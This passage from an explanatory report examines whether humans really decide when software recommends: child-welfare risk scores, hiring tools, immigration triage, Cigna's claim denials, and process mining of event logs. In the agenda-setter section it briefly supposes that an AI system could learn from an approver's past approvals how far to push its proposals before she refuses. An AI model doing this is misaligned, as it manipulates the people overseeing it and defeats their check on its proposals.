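A default can also bring in more families without finding more who need help. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) examined a later version of the model and found that staff became much more likely to investigate non-abuse referrals in the high-risk group. But the probability that the agency accepted the child for services after such an investigation fell by 8 percentage points. Other policy changes probably explain part of the drop, because acceptance also fell after abuse referrals, which the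 county has to investigate regardless of the score.

### Staff decisions when the scores were wrong

The 61 percent figure does not show whether staff rejected the right recommendations. A software fault in the first version made it possible to check this. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had a history, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the scores staff saw. They used records from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out calls the county had to investigate by law, calls about families already under investigation, and calls without a score. That left 11,802 referrals.

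| Referrals | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory on screen by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| All other referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

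After the tool was introduced, staff screened in more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. The share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the agency investigates as many families as its resources allow.

Staff also caught many of the scores that were too low. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This makes it hard to explain why the screen-in rate for these referrals rose from 58 to 71 percent when the county introduced the tool. The study cannot identify the cause because the score, the label and the need for a supervisor's approval were all introduced in the same month.

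Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high, which they noticed mainly at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57 percent of the families the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway, since the overall investigation rate was 45 percent.

A "correct" score is the one the model should have displayed, which may differ from the child's actual risk. But outcomes after investigation support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

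De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did so well. Screeners had heard the call and could open the underlying records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The score came without an explanation, which may have led them to check the records, although an explanation might also have exposed the fault sooner. The county has since replaced the model, and screeners who have always had a score may be worse at noticing a wrong one.

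### Two ways to measure racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed the workers who made them. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children, but the workers' actual decisions narrowed it to 9 percent. In interviews, the workers said they weighed the family's whole situation and adjusted for things they thought the tool handled badly. The main result held in an updated dataset that the county later sent the team (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022).

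The 20 percent figure is hypothetical, because the tool has never decided alone. The figure also depends on the rule the researchers used to turn scores into decisions. A narrower gap does not prove that decisions were better, since that would require knowing which children needed an investigation.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people corrected the algorithm, because the two studies used different baselines. Workers with a tool can produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or workers without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared Allegheny's decisions before and after the launch and found a slight fall in screen-ins for Black children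 and a slight rise for white children.

An organization needs the first comparison, between people and the tool alone, to judge whether overrides help, and the second to judge whether to have the tool at all. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also argues that a tool meant to improve decisions added to call screeners' workload by making decisions more complicated and leaving screeners to correct its biases.

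### How a proposer gets past a veto

Allegheny's screeners hear every call, but many approvers see only what someone else has selected. Political scientists were studying the power to choose what others see decades before anyone used software to rank cases.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who studied power only by recording who won open disputes. They argued that people also have power if they can keep a dispute from arising. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to criticize a university policy at a faculty meeting and then says nothing. The policy's supporters win without a vote, and the minutes record no disagreement. Similarly, a log of overrides does not include an applicant whom the software ranked so low that no recruiter opened the file.

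In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much a proposer can gain. Their "setter" makes one proposal, which the approver can accept or reject but not amend. If she rejects it, the status quo continues. They were thinking of public budgets, where officials who want to spend more choose the figure that voters accept or refuse.

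Suppose a county director must approve a staffing plan. The agency has 20 caseworkers, she wants 50, and the planner who writes the proposal wants 90. She dislikes having too many as much as having too few. The status quo is 30 away from what she wants, so any plan up to 80 is no worse for her than rejection:

**highest acceptable offer = 2 × approver's ideal − status quo = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80**

The planner proposes 80, or 79 to be safe, and she approves it. She has a full veto and nobody has overruled her, yet the result is 30 caseworkers away from her preferred number and only 10 from the planner's.

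Small changes in the rules alter the result considerably.

| Situation | Highest offer she accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has 20 caseworkers | 80 | 80 |
| The agency has 40 | 60 | 60 |
| The agency has none | 100 | 90, the planner's own ideal |
| It has 20, and rejecting a plan takes effort she values at 5 caseworkers | 85 | 85 |
| It has 20, and she can amend the plan | Not applicable | 50 |

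The worse the status quo, the more the planner can get. The planner also gains when refusing takes effort, as it does in software that makes "accept" the easy button. The person responding to the plan benefits far more from the right to amend it than from the right to refuse it.

The model assumes that the planner knows her preferences and that she cannot ask for a second proposal. Real approvers often can, and a planner who pushes too hard may lose their trust. An AI system could fill the planner's role without having preferences of its own, because its vendor or the manager who configured it could steer its proposals towards 90. Training on her past approvals could also teach it how far from 50 it can go before she refuses.

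Allegheny's tool is not an agenda setter in this strict sense, because the screener has only two options and both are always available. Its influence is similar to the kind in the fourth row of the table, where refusing takes extra effort.

### Job applicants and the employer's agent

Hiring software can affect both which applicants a recruiter sees and how she compares them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied the comparison by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity-group memberships to indicate whether candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

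People who had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones chose candidates from each group at equal rates. People whose AI recommendations favoured one group chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. Under some conditions the bias influenced even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

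These results look much worse than Allegheny's, although participants could read the résumés. This may be partly because the candidates were about equally good, so participants lost little by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment does not show that people would choose a plainly weaker candidate because an AI system recommended it. But recruiters face many near-ties, and a system that broke them consistently across thousands of vacancies would affect who gets work.

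Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. In the lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, he says the company's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*.

US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly handed its software a job they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's criteria by rote. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling did not decide whether they were. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims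 against the company, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people with age discrimination claims join the case together, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

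Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. SCHUFA made a similar argument about lenders in the European credit case. Some facts support Workday's argument, since customers turn on and configure the disputed features, and one employer may rely on a score that another ignores. But if every job needs its own trial, few rejected applicants could afford to find out whether the employer relied on the score.

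The filings also show how much the case depends on records. To belong to the age group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Applicants cannot supply that evidence, because a rejection email looks the same whether or not software ranked the application. Workday adds that the data exchanged in the case contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

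Workday's own comparison is also weak. The company points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so those reports could look alike even if the features changed who got interviews. A better comparison would record, for each application, whether a feature was on, what score it gave, where the application appeared in the recruiter's list, whether anyone opened it, and who or what rejected it.

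One of the disputed features, Fetch, searches past applicants and shows some of them to recruiters. Even a complete log of rejections would not show how Fetch affected the applicants it left out, since nobody rejected them for the new job.

### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an official should look at and what action to consider. A November 2024 notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes the Home Office's explanation that the software recommends a next step by applying "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. The aim is to save officials time searching for the next suitable record.

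Immigration officials may keep formal authority over every case they open, but the rules influence which cases they open, which is literally agenda-setting power. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK. The Home Office still would not list all the actions that IPIC recommends, saying that migrants might submit false information to influence the tool.

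The documents reportedly show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have less time to change an acceptance, even a mistaken one, than a rejection. An official with a backlog therefore has two small reasons to accept. In the staffing example, having to write an explanation would be part of the effort that raised the acceptable offer from 80 to 85.

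Asking officials to explain only their rejections is practical because their objections can help programmers find bad rules, while writing a reason for every acceptance would take up much of the time that the software saves. But an auditor could then read why officials disagreed with IPIC and would find nothing about why they agreed, although an unexamined acceptance may lead to a wrongful detention. One compromise is to require reasons for all rejections and for a random sample of acceptances.

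This evidence doesn't show how closely officials examine the recommendations, because that would require data on their decisions. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. The group filed the complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with IPIC and a related tool for GPS ankle tags, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International estimates that the tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the systems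 that the government was testing or using.

### What an override log has to contain

Organizations often count overrides to show that people remain in charge. A log of only the recommendation and the final decision is enough for that count, but it leaves out most of the influence described by Bachrach and Baratz and by Romer and Rosenthal. An auditor needs at least four more kinds of information.

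| What to log | Example | What an auditor can then test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and options the approver never saw | Applicants below the cut-off for a recruiter's list | Whether she would have wanted any of them |
| The order of the rest, with their scores | An applicant's place on the recruiter's screen | Whether she mostly picks from the top |
| The default, and what happens if nobody acts | Investigation after a high-risk score | Whether decisions change when the default does |
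| The effort each choice costs | A written reason, a supervisor's approval, a shorter time to reverse | Whether she disagrees less when it takes more work |

Nobody can review every case the software hides, so auditors need to check a sample. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software shows the recruiter 50, and she interviews five without overriding anything. An auditor then gives her 100 of the 950 hidden applications, without their scores, and she says she would have interviewed four. That suggests she would have interviewed about 38 of the 950. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 94, but even 10 is twice the number she interviewed.

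To test the effect of order, the software could shuffle applicants with nearly equal scores and record whether the recruiter's choices depend on the applicants themselves or on their positions in the list. A log of her usual choices can't separate these effects, because the top applicant may be both the easiest to see and the best.

The effect of a default is sometimes easier to study because the default applies from a fixed score. In Allegheny's first version, a child with a removal score of 17 had almost the same estimated risk as one with a score of 18, but only the score of 18 triggered the mandatory label. If staff had screened in 50 percent of referrals scoring 17 and 62 percent of those scoring 18, most of the 12-point difference would probably have come from the label and the need for approval. The auditor would need each referral's removal score, which could differ from the higher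 of the two scores on the screen.

The log should also record attempts to override. When a screener asks to screen out a high-scoring call and the supervisor refuses, the final entry looks like agreement with the tool. Anyone counting overrides would misclassify that call and miss the supervisor's authority over it. Each entry should therefore show who made the first choice, who changed it and whether either had seen the score by then.

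Effort is the hardest item to record, because some of it lies outside the software. The county's FAQ includes a question about whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". A screener may expect more blame if she overrides a high score and the child is hurt than if she investigates a family needlessly. An auditor can learn about this from interviews, or from how managers have treated staff whose overrides turned out badly.

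## Insurance denials and loan applications: decision paths read from event logs

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors signed off on denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

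PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. Software flags claims that don't match the list. A medical director (a doctor the insurer employs to review claims) then signs the denials electronically, in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The medical director who signed his letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no vitamin D deficiency before the test, although his doctor had found the deficiency through that test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and judged the test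 necessary, and Cigna paid.

Some of the most important decisions were about what went on the list. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The officials who approved that change probably had more real authority over those claims than the doctors who later signed the denials.

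Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that doctors do examine the claims, and that nobody loses care because the reviews happen after treatment.

### The lawsuit over who made the decision

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some patients argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that medical directors did make these decisions, using PxDx. Drozd held that the promise could not reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He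 also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

As in the Workday case, the judge assumed the allegations were true and did not find that PxDx worked this way. But the case now depends on who decided, and the patients can pursue it without first proving that Cigna owed them the money.

Three of the six original plaintiffs lost this part of the case because of Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. She knew Cigna had refused to pay, but she could not see which route her claim had taken inside the company.

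Both sides restated their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

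By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients as a class. The court scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

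California responded to automated denials with *SB 1120* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025 (the law firm Proskauer, *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*). Under the law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

California already had a similar rule about who may deny care, and the patients suing Cigna rely on it. Newer provisions require the software to consider the patient's own history and circumstances where applicable, and require insurers to let the regulator inspect it, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). A system that only compares two codes might not meet the first requirement. But the guidance sets no minimum time for a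 doctor's review, so an inspector who finds that a doctor signed in two seconds still has to show that the doctor did not decide.

In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Under this model, private companies use AI to review requests for certain procedures in six states. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, software may approve a request automatically, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

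CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from their reviews. To discourage wrongful refusals, it audits their decisions, cuts their pay for inaccuracy and withholds payment for refusals overturned on appeal. Still, the clinician works for a company that earns money when Medicare doesn't pay. EFF adds that little is known about the companies' AI systems and that AI recommendations often sway the people who check them.

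CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the companies to have a clinician conduct a medical review and "confirm" that a request does not meet the criteria. The word "confirm" suggests that the clinician often sees an answer before starting the review. The guide also lets companies dismiss requests with missing or invalid information without reviewing medical necessity. Dismissals don't count as refusals, so an auditor would have to check them separately.

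The program started poorly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. CMS told the Washington State company that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Two of the companies replied that they had fixed most of their problems, and one of them called the problems purely technical. The letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed.

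In May 2026 GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that substantially affects patients and providers. Hanson reports that GAO also found the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the program running expires on 11 December 2026.

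Under one part of the CMS rule, a clinician's review should come before every refusal. CMS can check this without judging any medical question. Each request has a tracking number, so with enough time-stamped records, software can check the order of events in every case.

### Six invented claims

Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct how work actually flows. Wil van der Aalst, a Dutch computer scientist, developed much of the field from the late 1990s onwards. An event log needs a case (here, a claim), an activity and a time. To investigate who decides, analysts also need the "resource", the person or system that performed the activity.

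Suppose an insurer has an official five-step procedure for claims that software recommends denying: the claim arrives, the software recommends denial, a nurse checks the claim, a doctor reviews it, and the insurer sends a letter. This is the log for two claims.

| Case | Activity | Resource | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 3 | Claim received | Claims system | 09:00:00 |
| Claim 3 | Denial recommended | Claims system | 09:00:01 |
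| Claim 3 | Letter sent | Claims system | 09:00:02 |
| Claim 3 | Doctor's review | Dr Adler | 16:40:10 to 16:40:14 |
| Claim 5 | Claim received | Claims system | 10:15:00 |
| Claim 5 | Denial recommended | Claims system | 10:15:01 |
| Claim 5 | Nurse's check | Nurse Bell | 11:02:00 to 11:08:00 |
| Claim 5 | Doctor's review | Dr Chen | 14:20:00 to 14:24:00 |
| Claim 5 | Letter sent | Claims system | 14:24:05 |

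The next table condenses the log for all six claims.

| Claim | Amount | Steps after the recommendation | Doctor's review time | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | Dr Adler, letter | 2 seconds | Deny |
| 2 | $210 | Dr Adler, letter | 3 seconds | Deny |
| 3 | $350 | Letter, Dr Adler | 4 seconds | Deny |
| 4 | $640 | Nurse Bell, Dr Adler, letter | 6 seconds | Deny |
| 5 | $900 | Nurse Bell, Dr Chen, letter | 4 minutes | Deny |
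| 6 | $1,400 | Nurse Bell, Dr Chen, letter | 7 minutes | Pay |

The first step is **discovery**, in which the software counts how often one activity directly follows another and draws a map with the activities as boxes and the counts on the arrows between them. After the recommendation, three claims go to the nurse, two go straight to a doctor and one goes straight to the letter. The software doesn't need a description of the official procedure to draw this map. With thousands of claims the map would be hard to read, so analysts usually hide the rarest arrows. That can be a mistake in an investigation, because the rare path may be the illegal one.

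**Conformance checking** compares each claim's path with the official procedure. Only claims 4, 5 and 6 match it. A common method counts the fewest changes that would make a claim's path match the official one. Claims 1 and 2 need one change each, adding the nurse's check. Claim 3 needs three changes, which are adding the nurse's check, removing the letter from its early position, and inserting it after the doctor's review.

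Claim 3 is the most revealing because the insurer sent the letter more than seven hours before Dr Adler opened the claim, so her review can't have affected it. An investigator who finds this pattern doesn't need to argue about how long a proper review takes, but should first check that "letter sent" records when the letter was sent, since some systems record when they draft it, and that the two systems' clocks agree.

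The **handover-of-work network** shows who passes cases to whom. Van der Aalst, Hajo Reijers and Minseok Song described the technique in *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs* (2005). An analyst draws a line from one resource to the next when a case moves between them, and thickens it with each further case. Dr Adler receives three of her four claims directly from the claims system, while Dr Chen receives both of his from Nurse Bell. The two doctors have the same job on the official chart, but Dr Adler is usually the first person to see her claims, after the software has recommended a denial.

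**Decision mining** looks for the rule behind a fork in the map. *Decision Mining in ProM* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) treats each fork as a classification problem, in which the data logged about a case is used to predict which branch it takes. In the invented log, every claim of $350 or less skips the nurse and every claim of $640 or more goes to her. Someone may have set a $500 limit that isn't in the official procedure.

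Six claims cannot establish where the limit is, or even that the rule depends on the amount. Perhaps the small claims were all for blood tests, and blood tests skip the nurse. Decision mining also does not reveal who set the rule, so the investigator has to find the setting in the software and ask who changed it. At Cigna, decision mining could have shown when claims for the nerve test stopped going straight to payment, but an investigator would have needed the 2014 presentation to learn why.

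The median review time in the log is five seconds. Dr Chen's two long reviews raise the mean to nearly two minutes, so an insurer that reported only the mean would make its reviews look much more thorough. The doctors left five of the six recommendations (83 percent) unchanged. Dr Adler changed none of four and Dr Chen changed one of two, but Dr Chen had the two largest claims, which may have been harder.

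### A Dutch lender's loan applications

Real logs are bigger and messier. For the 2017 BPI Challenge, an annual process-mining competition, Boudewijn van Dongen of Eindhoven University of Technology published a Dutch lender's log. It covers 31,509 loan applications from 2016 and contains 1,202,267 events, or about 38 per application. The resource column lists 149 users by number instead of name.

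The busiest user in such a list may not be a person. In the lender's log, User_1 is an automated account that registers online applications and records their first changes of status. An analyst who did not know this might conclude that one employee starts most of the lender's work and, from the handover network, that this employee passes cases to the staff who phone applicants.

An analyst can often recognize automated accounts because they are active at night, finish several steps within a second and never do tasks that require a phone call. But knowing that an account is automated doesn't reveal much about the software's influence. The lender's system makes a first assessment of an application before an employee completes the application with the customer. The log records that the application reached the next status, but not the rule or model behind the assessment. To find out how much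 the first assessment influences the final outcome, an analyst would need its result for each application to compare with that outcome.

Even the step names can mislead, and anyone who mined this log without its documentation would place the decision at the wrong step. "A_Accepted" means that the lender sees a possibility of making an offer, not that it has approved the loan. The customer still has to choose an offer and send documents, and the lender checks them before it pays. A finished, successful application has the status "A_Pending".

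Changes in the status of an application or an offer have a single timestamp in the log, so the entry for a refusal does not show how long anyone considered it. Tasks such as validating an application have entries for starting, pausing, resuming and finishing, so an analyst can subtract the pauses and estimate how long an employee worked on the file. The provenance graphs in the King's College London study had no such entries for the officer's review.

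The log also includes the amount requested, the purpose of the loan and the terms of each offer, so analysts can look for rules behind the lender's refusals. For the competition, the lender mostly asked about delays, missing documents and customers who request several offers. The log can help show who decides, but the lender collected the data to speed up the process.

### Logs in which some of the workers are AI agents

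AI agents fit the same format. One run can serve as the case, each tool the agent uses as an activity, and the agent, a supervisor or another program as the resource. Unlike ordinary software, an agent may take a different path each time it receives the same task, so the map has to come from many runs.

Fabiana Fournier, Lior Limonad and Yuval David apply process discovery to agents' execution records in *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025). They also look for causal links between steps and have a language model read the agents' specifications, to separate variation the developers intended from variation they did not. This extends conformance checking to cases where the official procedure is a loosely worded prompt. The method is meant for developers debugging a system. It shows where behavior varies, which helps locate the points where an agent decides, but someone still has to work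 out which of those points affect the outcome.

Mixed workflows create two further problems. First, an agent may work through an employee's account. If the insurer gave Nurse Bell an AI assistant that used her login, the log would show "Nurse Bell" beside the assistant's checks, and the handover network would show them as human steps. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account and record on whose behalf it acts.

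The second problem is choosing what counts as a case. An agent may look up one coverage policy and use it for forty claims, and a doctor may sign fifty denials with one click. A traditional log has to copy that click fifty times, once per claim, which makes one decision look like fifty. Newer "object-centric" logs can link one event to several things, so an investigator would see one signature linked to fifty claims, which more accurately shows what the doctor did.

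### Does a fast signature mean nobody decided?

An average review time does rule some things out, because times cannot be negative and a low average leaves little room for long reviews:

**largest possible share of reviews lasting t seconds or more = average ÷ t**

An average of 1.2 seconds means that at most 12 percent of the PxDx reviews could have lasted ten seconds or more, and at most 2 percent could have lasted a minute or more. People read silently at roughly four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words. If the average is right, Cigna's doctors could have reread the coverage policy for at most a small fraction of the claims.

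The doctors may not have needed to review each claim separately. When a doctor signs a batch, the time per claim is the time for the batch divided by the number of claims. If fifty claims were for the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis, she could read the policy once, look down the column of codes and sign, and she would have made one real decision about the group. An analyst can identify batches by signatures that share a timestamp, then check whether the claims in each batch were alike. But one decision can cover a group only if the codes contain everything that matters, and Van Terheyden's case suggests that they sometimes don't.

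Easy cases could also explain the fast signing. PxDx was meant to catch mismatches, and a mismatch may take a second to confirm. If the cases were easy, we would expect doctors to take longer over unusual claims, as Dr Chen may have done with claim 6. Equal times for hard and easy claims would count against this explanation, and planted errors would test it more directly. Other doctors could also review the full files for a random sample of denials, without knowing the first decision. Fast signing would be doing little damage if they reversed 3 of 200 denials, but a great deal if they reversed 60.

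Even the good result would not show that the first doctor had decided anything, because an accurate rule produces accurate denials whether or not someone reads them. That matters in the Cigna case because the plans, as the patients describe them, promised a doctor's determination.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample of denials. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would have learned nothing from appeals about the other 95 percent. In May 2023, ProPublica reported figures from the chair of a congressional committee on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different product. Members appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80 percent of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 16 percent of all refusals. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

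Finally, the doctor may study the medical record in another system, or discuss the claim with a colleague, and open the approval screen only to sign. Dr Adler's six seconds on claim 4 would be weaker evidence of a cursory review if she had just read a page of notes from Nurse Bell. An investigator can test this by joining the claims log to the access log of the medical records system.

This last explanation fits PxDx badly. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records, and Cigna's own description of the review mentions codes, the policy and basic information from the claim, but not the patient's file. So the two sides may agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether comparing codes with a policy is a medical decision, which timestamps can't settle.

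### Work that leaves no log

Process mining can study only the steps that a system records. The PxDx log would begin when a claim arrived, years after the choices that determined its outcome. A former official who helped conceive the program said that some executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. Neither their concern nor the legal advice would appear in any claim's log. Investigators have to look for such evidence in presentations, emails and testimony, which is partly why the lawsuit has involved millions of pages.

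Event logs also omit informal work during a case. A nurse may warn a doctor about a claim in the corridor, and the log will show an unexplained reversal. A manager may tell staff to stop questioning the software, and the log will show growing agreement with it. Analysts therefore usually show the map to the people who do the work and ask what is missing. These employees may have reasons to leave things out, but they can also explain that an arrow that looks like misconduct was caused by something else, such as a broken scanner.

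### The same log as a stopwatch for staff

According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna measured productivity with the same figures that later suggested its doctors weren't reading claims. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow, so the scorecard may have helped cause the short reviews. An investigator who only timed the doctors would blame them for behavior the scorecard may have encouraged.

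This is a good reason to mine the managers' part of the process too: the targets, the queue size and the number of claims per doctor. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months spent about 40 hours on them, at 1.2 seconds a claim. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, so no individual doctor could have chosen to review that queue properly.

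A few countries give employees some protection. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over technology that can monitor staff behavior or performance, and process mining normally qualifies. Elsewhere an employer can often decide alone. Replacing names with numbers, as the Dutch lender did, helps when outsiders analyze the data but does much less inside a small department. In the invented log, any manager could tell the two doctors apart by their review times. The insurer could instead let an outside auditor hold the detailed log and give managers results only for groups large enough to hide an individual, with exceptions for suspected misconduct such as the letter in claim 3. For that letter, the person responsible is probably whoever configured the software to send letters before the review, and that person does not appear in the log.

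## The Uber test-car death: responsibility charts and misplaced blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel with her phone streaming a television show. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

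Unlike the invented insurance log, the evidence in Tempe showed the engineering and staffing decisions behind the death, but the courts convicted only the person in the driver's seat.

### What the software detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The modified Volvo was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 350 feet from Herzberg when its radar first detected her.

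| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Braking held back for one second |
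| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alert to the driver and a plan to slow gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. So although it tracked her for more than five seconds, it kept treating her as a new object and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

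### Uber's choices on braking, staffing and supervision

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could still prevent the crash after the wait, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

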